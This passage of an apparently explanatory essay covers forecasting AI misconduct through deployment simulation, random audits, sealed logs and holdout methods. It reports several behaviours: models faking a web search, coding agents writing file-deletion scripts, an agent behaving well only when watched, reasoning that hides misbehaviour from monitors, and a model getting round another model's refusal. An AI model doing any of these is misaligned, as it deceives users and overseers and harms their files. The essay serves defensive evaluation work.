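The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate in fact roughly tripled. Over all 20 faults, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave the same as GPT-5.2. They did better only on the 11 faults whose rates changed a lot, where they were closer than that assumption in 8 cases.

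To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced its real rates, but the biggest errors remained, so these errors came mainly from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, and much less from changes in what users asked. If the setting had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

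Models also could not easily distinguish the replayed conversations from real use. When GPT-5.2 classified whole transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of ordinary tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because they run commands and change files. OpenAI has another model make up the tools' responses, using the original session and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. One trigger for this awareness may be a tool error or a file that has changed since the model last looked at it, as a commenter suggested under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety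 Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### What an accurate forecast leaves open

A forecast succeeds when the grader finds about as many faults after the release as it found before. If the grader misses the same faults both times, the record can be misleading even when the forecast is perfect. In the invented example where training leaves 20 deletion scripts, the monitor raises 9.2 flags per 100,000 turns for 28 faults. An ideal simulation would correctly forecast the 9.2 flags, but the developer would still not know about the other 19 faults.

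The low rate of test recognition helps catch a model that behaves well only when it notices a test. But the masked agent described earlier, which behaves well whenever a reviewer will read the log, would pass the simulation and then have the same clean record after release.

The conversations come from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the same conversations can be used for both training and simulation. Unless a developer keeps the two sets separate, the simulation may replay conversations that the new model has already trained on.

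Deployment Simulation still helps with contamination because it lets a developer change one thing at a time. The developer can give the same conversations to the old and new checkpoints and score both sets of replies with the same grader, so a change in users' requests cannot explain a difference in scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares one simulation with another for this reason. The developer can also run a new kind of grader on every checkpoint's stored replies. But changes to the simulation itself can make the comparison invalid. OpenAI altered its simulation system so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check its forecasts for that model. A developer could avoid this by scoring the old forecasts before retiring the old version.

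The Astra simulation shows why a second kind of grader would help. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. The monitor judged misconduct partly from the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. If the monitor's catch rate for Astra were only 47% of its rate for Sol (34 divided by 73), the two models would have misbehaved equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely, since OpenAI found that many severe kinds of misconduct are plain from the actions alone, but a smaller drop could still explain part of the fall in flags.

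### Why prompts from past failures forecast poorly

The six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts mostly don't fit an explanation of overfitting, which happens when a developer improves a model's results on particular tests more than its conduct.

Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremism. The models had no failures on that part of the test, so it predicted no change, which counted as an error. Two more were about help with violent wrongdoing. Overfitting would make the test too optimistic, but in both of these cases it predicted a rise in failures and the real rate fell. Only the prediction about sexual content in GPT-5.2 was too optimistic. Failures on the test fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. The simulation also predicted a fall there, even though it used ordinary conversations that hadn't been selected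 for past failures. Without the three extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7, a much smaller gap than when those cases are included.

The way OpenAI chose the prompts probably explains more. The prompts cover a small and difficult part of what users ask, and a model can get worse at that part while improving elsewhere. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are difficult, and a new model fails on 4 of these instead of 2. If its failures on all other requests drop from 30 to 10, total failures drop from 32 to 14, even though the failure rate on a test of only difficult requests has doubled.

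Choosing test prompts by past failures can also make a new model look better than it is. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so some prompts are included because an older model happened to fail on them once. A new model that fails just as often overall would pass many of these by luck.

Difficult prompts are still useful for testing how a model handles rare, dangerous situations, which a random sample may not contain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a model that did significantly worse than its predecessor in deliberately hard conversations about self-harm, although bad replies did not increase in trials with real users. The decline may not matter in ordinary use, or the trials may have included too few of the conversations where it does.

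OpenAI has warned that working to raise scores on tests built from caught misconduct may keep selecting for models that misbehave only when unmonitored. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that two of its prompt injection tests came from the same data as the training examples, so they do not show how the model would handle new attacks. For Astra, OpenAI wrote several tests after training had finished. One of them tests what the agent does just after a second model refuses to let it run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra respects every restriction elsewhere. It also suggests that if a model reasons about its grading during a test, the test should be treated much like one the model saw in training.

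A test written after a model is trained is new only to that generation of models. If OpenAI uses the results to decide what to improve in the next model, it will need another new test to find out whether the improvement extends beyond the first test.

### What a clean random audit can establish

In a random audit, reviewers examine turns drawn by chance from all of a model's use, whether or not a monitor flagged them. Suppose that a fault occurs at rate p, and that a reviewer who examines a faulty turn catches the fault with probability s. If there are no false alarms, the chance of finding nothing in n independent turns is

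(1 − ps)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖˢ

This falls to 5% when nps equals the natural log of 20, which is very close to 3. A clean audit therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the fault rate of about

p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

If reviewers would catch every fault and find none in 100,000 turns, the upper bound on the fault rate is 3 per 100,000, at 95% confidence. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the matching figure for a sample of this size, in which a fault with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The bound rises to 30 per 100,000 if reviewers catch only one fault in ten, as the old monitor did with deletion scripts, and to 300 per 100,000 if they catch one in a hundred.

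The value of s matters as much as the number of turns, and developers can estimate it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the monitor that reads the company's coding-agent sessions. Staff had labelled 21 real transcripts as severe misconduct, and over repeated runs the monitor rated them severe 97.6% of the time. To imitate faults nobody had thought of, OpenAI removed each category of misconduct from the monitor's instructions and ran it again. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, and people mainly review cases with that rating. With these figures, a clean audit of 100,000 turns would give a bound of about 3.1 per 100,000 for familiar faults and more than 6 for unfamiliar ones.

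The monitor still rated 95% of the severe cases at the next level down or higher. Reviewers could catch many more unfamiliar faults by also reading the transcripts at that level, but they would have far more to read. Somebody had already found all of the faults in these cases, and s could be much lower for a fault that leaves little trace in the log.

Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misconduct and found none. If their audit would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times, as they assumed, this result rules out new faults with rates above about 0.003%. Their evidence for the assumption is that the same kind of audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common and left clear traces.

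Developers can get a better estimate of s, the share of faults that reviewers catch, by planting faults in the logs and counting how many the reviewers find. Some of the planted faults should be hard to see, and developers should use the lowest plausible value of s for worst-case estimates. Very rare disasters are still impractical to rule out. Even with perfect reviewers, showing that a fault occurs less than once in ten million turns would take about 30 million turns without that fault.

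### How repeated use wears out test data

An audit or test also becomes less reliable when a developer consults it many times. Suppose that 100 checkpoints would each pass 90% of all possible sessions, and the developer tries each on 1,000 sessions. Chance alone will typically lift the best score to about 92.4%. If the developer picks that checkpoint and reports its score, the score will overstate the checkpoint's pass rate, even though no session entered the training data. The overstatement can grow if the developer uses each result to decide what to try next, because the changes gradually suit the quirks of those 1,000 sessions.

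*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a way to slow this down. The developer trains on one set of data and consults a second, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the developer asks for a score, the algorithm calculates it on both sets. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that there was no large gap between the training set and the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering once it has reported a set number of large gaps.

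With a threshold of about four points, a checkpoint that passes 92% of the training sessions and 91% of the holdout would receive a score of 92%. One with pass rates of 97% and 90% might receive 90.4%. The developer can detect overfitting without learning enough about the holdout to fit the model to the holdout's quirks. The developer can therefore use the same holdout for a very large number of checks, as long as only a limited number of them reveal a large gap.

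Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data in which 10,000 attributes had no connection with the label that a program had to predict. When the program used an ordinary holdout to help choose attributes, its accuracy on that holdout was above 60%, although it could do no better than 50% on new data. Thresholdout correctly estimated the accuracy at about 50%.

A developer could use Thresholdout with replayed conversations to choose between checkpoints without overfitting to the sample. But it does not protect against flaws in the grader's standard. It guarantees that the reported score will be close to the score the same grader would give on fresh sessions of the same kind. If the grader never flags deletion scripts, it will miss them in both the holdout and the fresh sessions. Thresholdout would then report a high pass rate, which would be accurate by that grader's standard.

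### Sealing logs and tracing their use

A developer must set the holdout logs aside before anyone reads them. If reviewers read everything first, they will tend to send the interesting failures to the training team, and the remaining logs will look cleaner than real use. The system can choose at random when it stores a session. It is safer to assign all of a customer's sessions together than one at a time, because they may involve the same files and nearly the same requests.

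Sealed logs protect against memorisation and biased selection, but not against a model that has learned the grader's standard from the other logs. They may be more useful later, if investigators discover a new kind of fault. Investigators can then search sealed logs from before and after a training run, knowing that no earlier reviewer influenced which sessions were included.

A developer also needs to record which logs it used to train each checkpoint. The entry for each checkpoint should list the graders and their versions, what each grader could read, and the tests that staff used to choose between candidates. With such a list, staff might have noticed much sooner that some graders were reading chains of thought. They could also use the record to find the last checkpoint not trained on a given monitor's flags and compare it with later ones.

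Logs can influence a model indirectly, so the list must cover more than the training files. Staff may write new examples based on an incident report, or a reward model may learn from flagged sessions and then score millions of others. The developer should count both as uses of the log. These records cost little compared with training a model, but staff have to update them as they work because reconstructing them later is difficult.

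### A different kind of grader

Auditors are most likely to find what the usual graders miss if they use different evidence. For the coding agent, they could search users' machines for leftover scripts, or ask customers a week later whether any files had disappeared. They could also change what the agent believes about its grader, as the o3 researchers did. Having another language model read the same log is easier, but the held-out judges described earlier lost much of their accuracy even though they were not used in training.

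Outside auditors can add some independence, but they usually have no access to private logs. Sheahan and Carroll tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The fault rates they estimated for three recent models were on average within a factor of about three of those in real use. The estimates were much less accurate for faults involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in those older chats.

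They also had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four companies, and acknowledged that it might be "marking its own homework". Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this is weak evidence of fairness because o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share its preferences. The ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic developed, on the 11 models that both covered. This agreement is more informative because Petri uses invented scenarios and comes from a different company. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both rankings may mostly reflect common, minor faults.

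### What regulators ask for

Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), providers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they reach the market must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a recruitment system might wrongly reject older applicants and then learn from records in which few older people got the job.

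The rule covers errors that reinforce themselves, which is a problem with conduct. It does not cover whether evidence of good conduct is still informative, so a provider could stop every error from reinforcing itself and still have a contaminated record. The rule also applies only to high-risk systems, which many chatbots and coding agents are not. It is debatable whether it applies to a model that stays fixed in use and changes only when the developer releases a new checkpoint.

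The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has paid more attention to test data. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can get planned updates to AI-based medical software authorised in advance. The manufacturer should describe how it will collect data for retraining and testing, keep the test data separate, and establish the right answer for each case. Other FDA guidance, on software that detects abnormalities in medical images, suggests that manufacturers who reuse test cases draw them at random from a larger, growing collection and limit how often each one is used. Developers should see only summary results, not the cases themselves, and a log should record every use.

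AI developers could adopt most of these practices directly. But medicine also has the biopsy, which can establish whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and software cannot change a biopsy's result by learning what radiologists like to see. The coding agent's nearest equivalent is the search of users' machines, and many other tasks, such as giving relationship advice, have none. Even in medicine, the answer counted as correct sometimes comes from a panel of radiologists. Software trained on the judgements of similar panels could learn their shared mistakes, and sealing the test cases would not reveal this.

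### The price of leaving evidence unused

All of these measures cost money. If a person needs two minutes to check a turn, an audit of 100,000 turns takes more than 3,300 hours. A developer cannot use sealed logs to improve the next model, even though they may contain the only examples of a rare fault. Sealing logs also means storing people's conversations for longer, which increases the harm if they leak. Users may also ask the developer to delete them.

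The hardest drawback to accept is that a developer may see a fault and leave it uncorrected. Suppose the agent still writes 20 deletion scripts per 100,000 turns, and only the search of users' machines finds them. At ten million turns a day, that is 2,000 scripts a day. Training on the search results may stop the scripts, but a later search will then be weaker evidence that the agent respects users' files. Customers will keep losing files if the developer leaves the results out of training to preserve that evidence.

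The developer can avoid part of this dilemma by protecting users without changing the model's weights. It can block the scripts, warn the affected customers, or stop using the agent for the work where the fault occurs. Blocking doesn't remove the model's tendency, so the developer should log each blocked attempt. Otherwise, the safeguard's effect will look like an improvement in the model. The developer can also discard the checkpoint and try a different training method, which weakens the check much less than training on its results.

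Sometimes only training will adequately fix a fault, and if the fault is serious, it would be wrong to withhold training to keep a better record. The developer can decide in advance how serious a fault must be to justify training, and prepare a replacement check that relies on different evidence. But good replacements are limited in number. For example, a search for leftover scripts can replace a monitor that reads the log, but it is harder to think of a replacement for the search.
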